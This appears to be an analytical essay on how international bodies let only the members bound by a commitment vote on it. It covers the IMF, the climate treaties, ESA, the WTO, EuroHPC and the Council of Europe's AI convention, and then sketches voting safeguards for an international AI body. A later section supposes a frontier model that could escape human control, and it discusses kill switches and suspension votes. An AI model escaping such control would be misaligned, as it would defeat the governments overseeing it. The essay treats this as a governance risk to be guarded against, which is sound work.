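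Creating the subset took much wider agreement than running it does. Gold (1969), then the IMF's general counsel, explains in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* that the amendment had to be accepted by three-fifths of the members, or 67 of 111. Changing the terms later was no easier. In 1997 the governors approved a one-off allocation, mainly for countries that had joined too late to receive SDRs in earlier rounds. This required another amendment, which had to be accepted by members with 85% of the votes. It could not pass without the United States, which holds more than 15% and did not accept it until 2009.

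Every IMF member is now a participant, so the voting rule excludes nobody. It is the most carefully drafted of the six rules, but it has rarely been tested against a determined group of non-participants.

### One climate conference for several treaties

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations' 1992 framework convention on climate change, whose members hold a conference each year. Later treaties bind only the states that ratify them. Governments had the same conference also serve as the meeting of the parties to each later treaty, instead of founding a new assembly each time.

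When the conference of the 1992 convention acts under the *2015 Paris Agreement*, Article 16 of the agreement allows only parties to the agreement to take decisions. States that belong to the convention but not to the agreement may take part as observers. If a member of the conference's bureau, the small group of officers who help to run it, comes from one of these states, the parties elect a replacement from among themselves for Paris business. Article 18 applies the same rules to the two committees that prepare the conference's work.

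Replacing officers closes a gap in the EU Council, where Denmark's minister can chair a meeting on the euro. The climate rule adds some complexity, since the bureau's membership may change when the conference moves from one treaty to the next.

The United States is the most important outsider. It never joined the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, so its delegates attended meetings under that treaty as observers. It left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. President Trump announced that month that the country would also leave the 1992 convention, but a withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. Until then, American delegates can take part in decisions under the convention, but they can only listen and speak when the conference deals with the Paris Agreement.

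One secretariat serves all the treaties, and its core budget comes mostly from contributions by parties to the 1992 convention. A state outside the Paris Agreement may therefore help pay for the staff who support the agreement. The much larger sums that rich countries provide for climate projects go through separate funds.

Decisions under the Paris Agreement are still hard to reach, even though only its parties can make them. Governments have never agreed on the voting majority in the conference's rules of procedure, so the conference decides almost everything by consensus, and any of the more than 190 parties can object to a proposal. A country that loses the right to decide therefore mainly loses a veto. This matters a good deal for the United States, whose objection alone could otherwise hold up rules on emissions reporting that it no longer has to follow.

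### Optional programmes at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has 23 member states. All of them fund its general budget and its science programme, but most of its spending goes to optional programmes, such as launchers and Earth observation, which each state may join or decline. Article XI of its founding convention gives each state one vote in the Council but bars it from voting on matters "concerning exclusively an accepted programme in which it does not take part".

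A programme passes through several votes:

1. A majority of all member states, currently 12, must accept it as an ESA programme.
2. A state that does not want to join must formally declare that it is not interested. Otherwise it has to contribute.
3. The participants adopt the programme's budget by a two-thirds majority.
4. On other matters that concern only the programme, a simple majority of the participants present and voting is normally enough.

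The first step resembles the EU's authorisation vote. A programme with eight participants needs at least four outsiders to accept it. They usually have little reason to refuse, because they won't pay for it and may later want others to accept a programme of their own.

Under the convention, the Council has a quorum only if a majority of all member states attends, even when most of those present can't vote. Eight participants would need four non-participating states to attend before they could decide anything about their own programme. The EU Council avoids this by counting only participants towards the quorum.

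Participants share a programme's costs according to national income unless they all agree on another scale. Under any scale, a participant must normally pay at least a quarter of the percentage it pays towards the agency's compulsory activities. A state that provides 20% of that budget would have to pay at least 5% of the optional programme's costs. Without this minimum, a large state could make a token payment towards an expensive rocket and still have an equal say, because each participant has one vote. A state that falls more than a year behind with its contributions to a programme also loses its vote on it.

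A country outside ESA can also be given a vote. It may join an optional programme if all ESA members agree to cooperate with it, and the participants may then allow it to vote in the Council on matters that concern only that programme.

Space projects often cost more than planned, and only participants bear that risk. An annex to the convention lets a participant withdraw if overruns exceed 20% of the original budget. That protects a small state from an open-ended bill, but the remaining participants must then find the money or reduce the programme.

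### Why one country can block a trade agreement it hasn't joined

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives participants almost complete control of an agreement once it is inside the organisation, but makes it extremely hard to bring one in. Most WTO agreements bind all 166 members. An agreement among only some of them, called a plurilateral agreement, goes into Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. It creates no rights or duties for other members, and its participants make decisions under its own rules. For example, a committee of its parties runs the agreement on government procurement, and other WTO members can attend as observers.

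However, members must reach consensus to add an agreement to Annex 4, so a single formal objection is enough to block it. One example is the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, whose participants promise to make their rules for foreign investors clearer and their paperwork simpler. The agreement does not open markets, protect investments or let companies sue governments before arbitrators (Sauvant and Aggarwal 2026, *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*).

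Participants first tried to add the agreement at a WTO ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in early 2024. Comont (2026), in *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision*, thinks failure was largely predictable because they left too little time for discussion. India, South Africa and Türkiye then opposed it at successive meetings of the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences.

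The opposition shrank. According to IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*, South Africa announced in December 2025 that it would stop blocking consensus. Türkiye also withdrew its objection before the next ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé in March 2026. The United States, which had not joined the agreement either, chose not to object, according to WTTL's *India still rejects IFDA as WTO rule*. India alone blocked the agreement on 28 March. Kanth (2026), in *India blocks IFDA at MC14*, quotes India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, as saying that India had shown "the courage to stand alone".

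By October 2026 the agreement had 131 participants, or 79% of the WTO's members. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) counts 12 attempts to add it to the rulebook, all of which failed. In the EU, a group with that share of the states and at least 65% of the population could authorise itself to proceed in most policy areas.

India would have no new duties under the agreement, so its objections concern the WTO itself. As Shaikh, Vashisht and Aggarwal summarise them in a policy brief for an Indian research institute, India objects that WTO members never gave a mandate to negotiate on investment, and that admitting the agreement could undermine decision-making by consensus. The concern about consensus has some merit. If large groups can regularly write new rules inside the WTO, a country that stays out may later find that everyone treats those rules as the standard.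 It also can no longer trade its consent for progress on a subject it cares about, such as agriculture.

But these fears apply poorly to this agreement. It requires little even of those who join, and 94 of its supporters are developing economies. India's veto denies them the WTO's legal framework for a commitment that places no burden on India. The concern about precedent is a better reason to set conditions on plurilateral agreements in general than to refuse this one.

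India may be moving towards that position. On 16 September 2026 it circulated "guiding principles" for safeguards on plurilateral agreements, a few days after a BRICS summit recognised the need for ways to bring such agreements into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether this is a real change. The principles still have to become actual safeguards, and India has not promised to accept the investment agreement before members settle a wider package of WTO reforms.

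Some participants have also been inconsistent. On 16 October the WTO's group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries circulated a paper with strict conditions for plurilateral agreements, including that they stay within the organisation's mandate. India objects to the investment agreement on the same ground, yet 40 of the group's 64 members take part in it. The joint paper probably reflects what the group's most cautious members would sign, but it still makes India harder to portray as isolated on the principle, even if India was isolated at Yaoundé.

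### Using the staff without the consensus

The 67 participants in an agreement on electronic commerce, which was also blocked from Annex 4, have tried to get around the veto. They announced interim arrangements under which they would apply the agreement among themselves. They want the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives and keeps each state's ratification. They also want their own committee and support from the WTO secretariat, including in disputes.

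The resulting argument is more about shared resources than about the rules for online trade. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), Pakistan objected to the participants' plan to use the common institution without asking the other members, not to the content of the agreement. India wanted to know on what institutional basis the arrangements operated without consensus.

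Okonjo-Iweala replied that acting as depositary complied with international law and that WTO rules did not prevent it. At the General Council in October 2026, the United States said she had no authority to act as depositary for a blocked agreement, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

Pakistan's complaint is stronger for supporting a committee and helping to settle disputes than for keeping a file of ratifications, which costs very little and commits no other member to anything. Those two tasks take staff time away from work that concerns everyone, and all members pay the staff's salaries. The participants could answer much of the objection by covering those costs themselves, although this would not satisfy members who think consensus should control the use of the WTO's name.

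### How Europe votes on its supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers for Europe and supports "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to computing power for AI. Its members are the EU, some industry associations and a number of states. Canada became the 39th of these states on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Twelve of the 39 are outside the EU.

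The Commission always holds half of the governing board's votes on behalf of the EU. The states hold the other half, which the European Union's *Statutes of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* divide differently for each kind of task. The table describes the system as the EU adopted it in 2021.

| Task | Which states vote | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| General administration, such as the staff budget and new members | All, equally | The EU and at least half of the states |
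| Planning purchases and choosing where supercomputers go | EU member states only | The EU, and 55% of those states with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, and its later transfer or sale | States that contribute to it, in proportion to what they contribute | 75% of all votes |
| Research and skills | All states, then EU member states | The EU and 55% of all states, followed by the EU states' qualified majority |

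Canada can therefore help choose the executive director, but it cannot vote on which city gets the next supercomputer. If it contributed to a machine, it could vote on the tender for it.

Suppose Spain provides 60% of the states' contributions to a supercomputer and Portugal the other 40%. Spain then has 30% of all votes, Portugal 20% and the EU 50%. Spain and the Commission can approve a tender together because they have 80%. Portugal and the Commission fall short with 70%. Spain and Portugal cannot act without the Commission because they have only 50% between them.

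Observer states can normally speak but not vote, and industry associations attend on similar terms. A state that has left EuroHPC can still vote, but only on supercomputers it helped to pay for under the organisation's earlier 2018 rules. This is an unusually clear case of tying votes to payment, because the state is no longer a member.

In January 2026 the EU gave EuroHPC the task of supporting "AI gigafactories", facilities for developing and running very large AI models. They are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the existing mechanisms were not sufficient to support them. States must commit their share of the money for a gigafactory on their own territory before the call for applicants opens, and the EU provides extra money for gigafactories only if other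 members contribute at least as much.

The voting rules also gained a new paragraph on gigafactories, separate from the one on supercomputers, according to the legislative tracker BILL. The Council of the EU said the purpose was to adjust the states' voting rights to the new tasks. The Council also strengthened the safeguards on companies from non-participating states that want to join a gigafactory consortium. A country outside the EU can negotiate an agreement on whether its companies may join a consortium and use the facilities, so it gets access instead of a vote. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the call for applicants was open by the end of July.

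All delegations in the EU Council voted for the amendment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). Norway, Switzerland and the other participants outside the EU do not sit in that Council. They can propose a change to the statutes and vote on whether the governing board should pass the request to the Commission, but the 27 EU governments then decide. A non-EU participant's share of the votes can therefore change from one year to the next without that participant having a vote on that decision.

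### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and countries outside Europe can also join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications by late 2025.

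Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties made up only of the parties' representatives. They discuss how the convention is working, recommend how to interpret it and help to settle disputes. The text does not set the number of votes each party has or the majority a decision needs. The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. They will have to decide how many votes the EU gets. If it had as many votes as it has member states, it could outvote the other parties on almost anything that did not require consensus.

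The Conference can make recommendations but can't change the convention. Any party, the Conference or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion, the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text, and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. The Committee of Ministers consists of all 46 member states, including those that have not joined the convention.

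Suppose ten countries are parties, six from the Council of Europe and four from elsewhere, including Canada. All ten want a new duty to test AI systems before public authorities use them. Their proposal goes to a committee of 46 governments, 40 of which would not be bound by the duty. Canada has no vote there. The 40 could refuse to approve the proposal, but they could not impose an amendment that Canada disliked, because Canada could decline to accept it at the last stage.

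The separation of votes therefore does not extend to changes in the rules themselves. The reason is that the convention carries the Council of Europe's name, and the Council's members have an interest in keeping its treaties consistent. That interest would justify a right to comment or to delay. It is harder to see why a government that has declined the convention should help decide whether the parties to it may accept stricter duties.

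The parties have more control over who joins them. The Committee of Ministers may invite a country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the convention, but only if every party consents. A party from outside the Council of Europe must contribute to the Conference's costs, in an amount it agrees with the Committee of Ministers, while member states pay through the organisation's ordinary budget, whether or not they have joined the convention.

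### The six bodies compared

| Body | Who votes | What outsiders may do | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF's SDR Department | Participants, on matters exclusively its own | Vote on shared matters and on which matters are shared | Participants repay the running costs | Amendments need very large majorities |
| Climate conference, under the Paris Agreement | Parties to the agreement, by consensus | Attend and speak as observers | Parties to the 1992 convention fund the secretariat | Each of more than 190 parties can object |
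| ESA's optional programmes | Participants, on matters exclusively about the programme | Vote on whether ESA accepts the programme | Participants | The quorum depends on outsiders |
| WTO's plurilateral agreements | Participants, under the agreement's own rules | Veto the agreement's entry into Annex 4 | All members fund the secretariat | One outsider can block entry |
| EuroHPC | The EU and the states, in shares that depend on the task | Observers may attend and speak | The EU and contributing members | New tasks require new voting rules |
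| Council of Europe's AI convention | Parties, under rules they adopt by consensus | Council of Europe members vote on amendments | The ordinary budget, plus non-member parties | Outsiders can refuse amendments |

### When is a matter "exclusively" the participants' own?

The IMF's treaty and ESA's convention both use the word "exclusively" without defining it. A strict reading would cover almost no decisions, because nearly every decision takes up some staff time or sets a precedent. A looser reading would cover every decision that binds only the participants, however much it affects anyone else.

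Suppose eight ESA members run a Mars mission that will share a rocket with a weather satellite from another programme. If the eight postpone the launch by two years, the satellite has to wait too. The states paying for the satellite could reasonably argue that the delay is no longer exclusively a matter for the Mars programme. ESA's Council would presumably have to settle this by simple majority. A state that still disagreed could take the dispute to three arbitrators, though arbitration might take longer than rescheduling the launch.

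ESA ran the ExoMars rover with Russia as an optional programme. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ESA's Council voted unanimously to suspend the cooperation, and the rover missed its launch that year. The decision concerned more than the states that had paid for the rover, because relations with a non-member country affect the whole agency.

The IMF has a clearer procedure. All members, including those that do not participate in the SDR Department, vote on whether a matter belongs exclusively to that department. If the matter is classified as shared, a decision on it still needs a majority among participants. Non-participants can therefore use the classification to make a decision harder to adopt, but not to impose one.

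EuroHPC mostly avoids disputes over whether a matter "exclusively" concerns its contributors, because its statutes list the tasks assigned to them, such as supercomputer tenders. But a list covers only the tasks its drafters thought of, as the gigafactories showed. At the climate conference, who votes depends on the treaty under which the conference is acting. This is simple when a proposal clearly belongs to one treaty, but some proposals belong to two.

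In 2013, before the Paris Agreement existed, the climate conference set up a body to deal with the loss and damage that climate change causes in poor countries. The Paris Agreement later brought this body under the authority of its own parties. At the 2019 conference in Madrid, developing countries wanted both the conference's full membership and the Paris parties to oversee it. The United States, which was about to leave the agreement, wanted only the Paris parties to do so. This reversed the usual interests, because the United States was content to lose a say that might have made it responsible for paying, while the states staying in the agreement wanted to keep it involved. The conference left the question open.

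At the WTO, India made the broadest claim about what counts as a shared matter. It told the General Council that the arrangements for electronic commerce could create precedents with "fundamental ramifications". They might, but so could almost any decision by a subset. If a possible precedent were enough to give outsiders a veto, participants could never decide anything on their own. A better test is whether the decision changes what outsiders must do, what they may have to pay or how much they can use the common staff. Under that test, the request for the WTO secretariat's help with disputes would count as shared, but the content of the rules on electronic commerce would not, unless it altered other members' existing rights.

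## How could an AI body let members vote only on the commitments they share?

Designers of international AI bodies have thought more about how much power the United States and China should have than about which members should vote on which subjects. Four detailed drafts distribute votes by power, money or class of membership, but none of them changes who votes according to the commitment at issue. The rules of the IMF, the European Space Agency and EuroHPC can supply much of what these drafts lack, but they help little with the hardest case, in which a few members take a decision that could endanger all the others.

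### Voting clauses in existing proposals

The newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), offers little guidance on voting. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC describes a Council that takes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out and observers whom the Council may admit, but mentions no rule for counting votes.

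A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 AI governance bodies and documents on five features, including a budget and voting rules. WAICO had only one of the five, and it was still undecided who would pay and who would make decisions. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), though a country with a seat may not have a vote.

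Two draft treaties against artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of destroying humanity, contain similar limits on training but very different voting rules. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the treaty's conference of all parties, "Each Party has one vote." A 15-seat Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, makes most of its decisions by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six can keep a new limit on training in force if only ten attend and all vote.

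The other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) explains this choice by the two countries' large lead in AI. Other parties must obey the same limits but have no vote on them. The Council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. Only Council members pay for the regular budget.

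This draft ties the vote to payment and leaves most of the states it binds with a voice at best.

The veto in the same draft can also weaken safety. The head of its technical body could tighten a training limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval, "subject to the veto power of each Executive Council member". Either the United States or China could therefore make the stricter limit lapse by vetoing it.

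*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with non-EU members such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National representatives would form its board, and their voting power "could be partly weighted by each country's investment". Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive projects. Strategic decisions could require separate supermajorities of all full members and the founders.

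Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a work-in-progress plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. Countries would vote according to their shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, and the eight other founders would have 15% between them. Countries that stay out but refrain from training very large models would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would have no votes.

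Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree, but the draft treaty text omits this condition. Under that text, the United States could pass major decisions against the votes of all the other founders if it had the support of countries that had bought about 15% of the shares.

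The draft's list of major decisions includes deploying a model and releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but not starting a training run. The United States could presumably approve a training run by itself, within a safety policy that a supermajority had agreed.

The plan is based on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

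### Twenty states and three commitments

Suppose 20 states set up a body for AI. All 20 promise to report serious AI incidents to one another. Twelve of them also let inspectors check large computing clusters, the groups of linked chips used to train advanced models. Six of those 12 run a joint frontier project, which builds models that are among the most capable. Eight states take part only in incident reporting.

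Each state has one vote, and a decision needs 55% of the participants in the commitment concerned.

| Commitment | Participants | Votes needed | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Verification of clusters | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Frontier project | 6 | 4 | 3 |

If the body required 11 votes for everything, the six project states could never pass a decision alone, and the 12 verifying states could pass one alone only if at least 11 of them agreed. Counting only participants' votes solves this, as the EU Council has long done. Because the threshold is rounded to whole votes, the project's actual threshold is 67%.

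### Adding weight for money

States that pay for most of an expensive project will want more than an equal vote. International commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*, and the IMF and World Bank used weighted votes from the start. Developing countries opposed the practice in the 1960s and 1970s.

Suppose the six project states contribute 50%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the money. The table compares four ways to count their votes, each with a 55% threshold.

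| Rule | What is enough to pass a decision | Can the largest contributor block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Any four states | No |
| Votes in proportion to contributions | The largest contributor and any one of the next four | Yes |
| Both of these tests | The largest contributor and any three others | Yes |
| Half the votes equal, half by contribution | The largest contributor and any two others, or the next three with either of the smallest two | No |

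When only contributions count, the state that pays 4% has no voting power. It and the largest contributor together have 54%, which is too little to pass a decision, and any larger group that includes it and can pass a decision could also do so without it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) examines this gap between voting weight and voting power at the IMF, where each member has the same number of basic votes plus one for every SDR 100,000 of its quota.

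Requiring both tests seems best for the project. The partners cannot force the state that provides half the money to spend it, and that state still has to persuade three of them.

Members bound by incident reporting and verification should keep equal votes on those commitments, because the main burden is the duty to comply. If votes were weighted by payment and two of the 12 verifying states paid 60% of the inspectors' costs, those two could write the inspection rules for the other ten.

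### Who decides which commitment a matter belongs to?

The founding treaty should list the tasks that belong to each commitment, as EuroHPC's statutes do. The secretariat would then label each agenda item with its commitment when it sent out the papers, and most labels would cause no argument.

If all members voted to settle disputes, as they do at the IMF, the 14 non-participants could claim a say in anything the six project states did. A three-person panel would be safer, with one member chosen by the participants, one by the non-participants and the third by the first two. Any three states could ask for a ruling, which the panel would have to give within ten days. The European Space Agency's arbitrators are a partial precedent, but the idea of a panel that rules before the vote is inferred from the weaknesses of existing rules.

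The panel would consider how the decision affects outsiders' duties, costs and use of the common staff. An AI body also needs to ask whether the decision exposes outsiders to serious harm. Otherwise, a dangerous training run would count as the project's private business, because it imposes no duty or cost on anyone else unless something goes wrong.

Article XIV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the Executive Council change technical definitions by majority, but requires a formal amendment to change the treaty's purposes or voting procedures. The 20-state body should adopt the same protection. Otherwise seven verifying states could redefine "verification" to cover whatever they wanted to control.

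### Four decisions

The table applies the design to four decisions. In each case the secretariat proposes the label and the panel settles any dispute.

| | New reporting form | Inspection rule | Project budget | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Incident reporting | Verification | Project | Project, with a risk to all |
| Who votes | All 20; 11 needed | The 12; seven needed | The six; four needed, with 55% of contributions | The six, as for the budget, with a safeguard for the other 14 |
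| Who may speak | All 20 | All 20, but only the 12 see details of sites | All 20 on the total, the six on the details | All 20 |
| Who pays | All 20 | The 12 | The six | The six, including the cost of an outside review |
| Who can appeal | Any member | Any of the 12, and an outsider if the rule imposes a duty on it or discriminates against its companies | Any of the six, and an outsider if costs reach the common budget | Any member, before training starts |

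The reporting form binds every member, so every member votes on it. But the 12 verifying states can change it on their own, because a change needs only 11 votes. Suppose they add a question that makes every government list the location and size of its computing clusters. The other eight states would then have to disclose what they withheld by staying out of verification. Those eight could ask the panel to rule that the question belongs to verification, and the form would go ahead without it for them.

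Suppose the 12 participating states vote on whether to cut the notice that inspectors give from 14 days to two. Seven votes are enough to pass the change. A company from a non-participating state may own a data centre in one of the 12 and have to obey the new rule. The company's home government can explain the difficulties, but it has no vote because the company chose to operate there.

A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would be harder to justify than an inspection rule. Both superintelligence drafts would deny non-parties AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. If seven of the 12 verifying states could impose such a ban, it would hurt the other eight much more than an inspection rule would. Moving the vote to the full assembly would not help the eight, since the 12 have a majority there too. To protect the eight, the founding treaty would have to forbid the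 ban or require the consent of a majority of them.

Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. At €11 billion a year, the largest contributor to the joint project would pay €5.5 billion each year and the smallest €440 million. The other 14 states have no vote on this money as long as they cannot lose any of it.

If the six want to borrow with a guarantee from the whole body, all 20 should vote on the guarantee, but not on how the project spends the loan. Eleven votes should be enough once the six have signed a binding promise to compensate the others for any loss. The EU used such a promise for Greece in 2015. Requiring unanimity would risk the kind of veto that delayed the Ukraine loan in 2026.

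### A training run that endangers everyone

Suppose the project's scientists want to train a model that could do most AI research by itself. The model might help cure diseases, but it might also escape their control or help someone build a biological weapon. Four of the six participants, including the largest contributor, are in favour. Those four are a fifth of the body's 20 members, all of whom would share the danger.

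Somebody first has to recognise the danger, ideally before training begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It describes limits on what a model can do as preferable, but notes that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The 20-state body could trigger the safeguard at a published amount of computation or after worrying results from tests of the project's previous model. Relying on computation alone would miss a model that became dangerous through better methods.

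The table gives three possible safeguards. In each case the six must first approve the run under their own rule.

| Safeguard | What else the run needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority | Votes from eight of the 14 outsiders | Any seven outsiders |
| Safety veto | No objection from any member | Any one state |
| Delay with reasons | A published risk assessment, 60 days and a second vote | No outsider, if the project states vote for it again |

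The double majority protects outsiders without letting one hostile government block a decision alone. But seven states that pay nothing towards the project could demand money or access in return for their votes. The rule that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would have a similar effect if it included all 20 states. With a two-thirds threshold, a decision would need 14 of the 20 members and four of the six founders. Eight outsiders would have to agree if all six founders were in favour, and ten if only four were.

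Giving every member a veto protects against the case where one member's warning might be right and everyone else wrong, but it also makes obstruction much more likely. If each of the 14 outsiders had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a run for an unrelated reason, the chance that at least one would block it is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If blocking a run took seven objections, the chance would be about two in a million. That second figure is much too low because real governments form blocs, but the difference between the two rules would still be large.

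However, an unjustified approval could do more harm than an unjustified veto. The approval could kill people in countries that never had a say, whereas the veto would waste six governments' time and money and perhaps delay a cure. This is a good reason to give outsiders more protection here than they would deserve on a banking rule.

A delay is the mildest safeguard. Any three states could trigger it, and the six would then have to explain what might go wrong, how they would prevent it and why a safer model would not be enough. Independent experts would check the answer. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a partial precedent. But the six can wait out the delay if they have already made up their minds.

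The best choice is probably to use two levels of risk. Above the lower level, three states could demand a delay if they gave reasons. Above the higher level, where independent experts think the model could cause mass deaths or escape human control, the run would need the double majority. No organisation has tried this combination for AI, and its effect would depend largely on where the members set the two levels. All 20 members should vote on the levels before any of them knows which project a level will stop.

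These votes should only be able to stop or delay a training run. Outsiders should not be able to order the six to train a model, and no single state should be able to veto a restriction, as the United States or China could in the two-member Council. Countries outside the 20 would still have to rely on the good judgment of those inside for protection.

The body also needs a way to enforce a vote to suspend training. Forethought proposes putting kill switches in the project's data centres and giving the leaders of every founding state access to them, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project. In the 20-state body, the inspectors could also hold a switch and use it only when a valid suspension was in force. This might be the hardest part of the design to negotiate, because the switch would be an obvious target for sabotage.

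### One secretariat and three accounts

The three commitments can share an assembly. Its chair would call the items in turn, and the voting system would accept votes only from members entitled to vote on each one. If the chair came from a state outside the commitment being discussed, a deputy from a participating state would take over, much as the climate conference replaces officers from non-party states for Paris Agreement business. Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, gave every country one vote in an assembly and used weighted votes in a separate body, with the US share capped at 40%.

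The secretariat would keep separate accounts for general work, verification and the project. Staff who worked for more than one would record their hours, and the participants would repay the general account, as they do in the IMF's SDR Department. Draft treaties differ on who pays the common costs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would charge all parties on a scale based on the UN's, while MIRI's two-state Council would pay for everything itself. For a body of 20 with equal votes on general matters, it seems fairer for every member to pay something, with a low minimum for poor countries.

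Secret information is harder to share than staff. The 14 outsiders cannot judge a risky model if they know nothing about it, but the full technical file could help a spy or a competitor. Existing drafts partly address this. The two-state Council could show sensitive information to states it invited to a debate. In the 15-seat version, the agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give all parties enough information to judge the violation (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*).

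A workable compromise might have three levels:

- All 20 governments receive a summary of the danger, the safeguards and the experts' disagreements.
- Four security-cleared experts, chosen by the 14 outsiders, read the full file and advise those governments without passing on technical details.
- Only the six project states have access to the model itself.

The second level is an inference. Its weakness is that outsiders would have to trust four people, and they would have to trust the six states completely if nobody on their own side could read the file.

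Outsiders also need a fair chance to become participants. The body should publish its entry criteria, such as secure data centres, past compliance with inspections and a minimum contribution. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that an existing member guide each applicant through the process, as in Singapore's Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, and that the members then vote on admission. Forethought's draft treaty instead requires a two-thirds majority to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules. Admitting such countries unless members vote to exclude them is the better default for verification, where every additional participant makes cheating harder. There is more reason for caution in the project, because a newcomer could steal the model.

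If a seventh state joined the project, the number of votes needed would stay at four, and an eighth would raise it to five. Each new member would also leave fewer outsiders, which could eventually let one or two of them block a risky run. The European Banking Authority already has this problem with its double majority. A treaty could prevent it by moving the vote to all 20 states, with a two-thirds threshold, once fewer than six outsiders remained.

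### Would powerful states accept outside votes?

The most serious objection is that major states might refuse this arrangement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules on their own use. If states updated those rules by majority vote, a group of them could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or try to force a leading country to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block any update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also accepts that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.

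The Forethought series on an AGI project makes the largest concession to this concern. Its core idea is to give other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions, while the United States controls daily work. The 20-state design is more demanding, because a powerful state could lose an inspection vote seven to five. That state could protect itself by staying out of verification, but an inspection system without one of the main AI powers would not be worth much. It might reasonably insist that inspection rules also need the consent of states that own, say, 55% of the inspected computing power.

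Outside votes on a dangerous run are less threatening because they cannot force a powerful state to do anything. But they can still make it lose a lead over a competitor outside the body. A government that believes it is months away from a decisive advantage would probably resist even a 60-day delay.

Intelsat gives some reason to think the United States would share control of an AI body. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, yet it agreed that important decisions would need votes from its allies, and it later accepted a smaller share. Some of its motives were specific to the Cold War, when it wanted to win over developing countries, and it also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory. AI has greater military value, which makes sharing control harder, and if the United States expects its lead to grow, it has less reason to trade later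 influence for control at the start. But Forethought notes that American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines, so allies have more bargaining power than they had in 1964.

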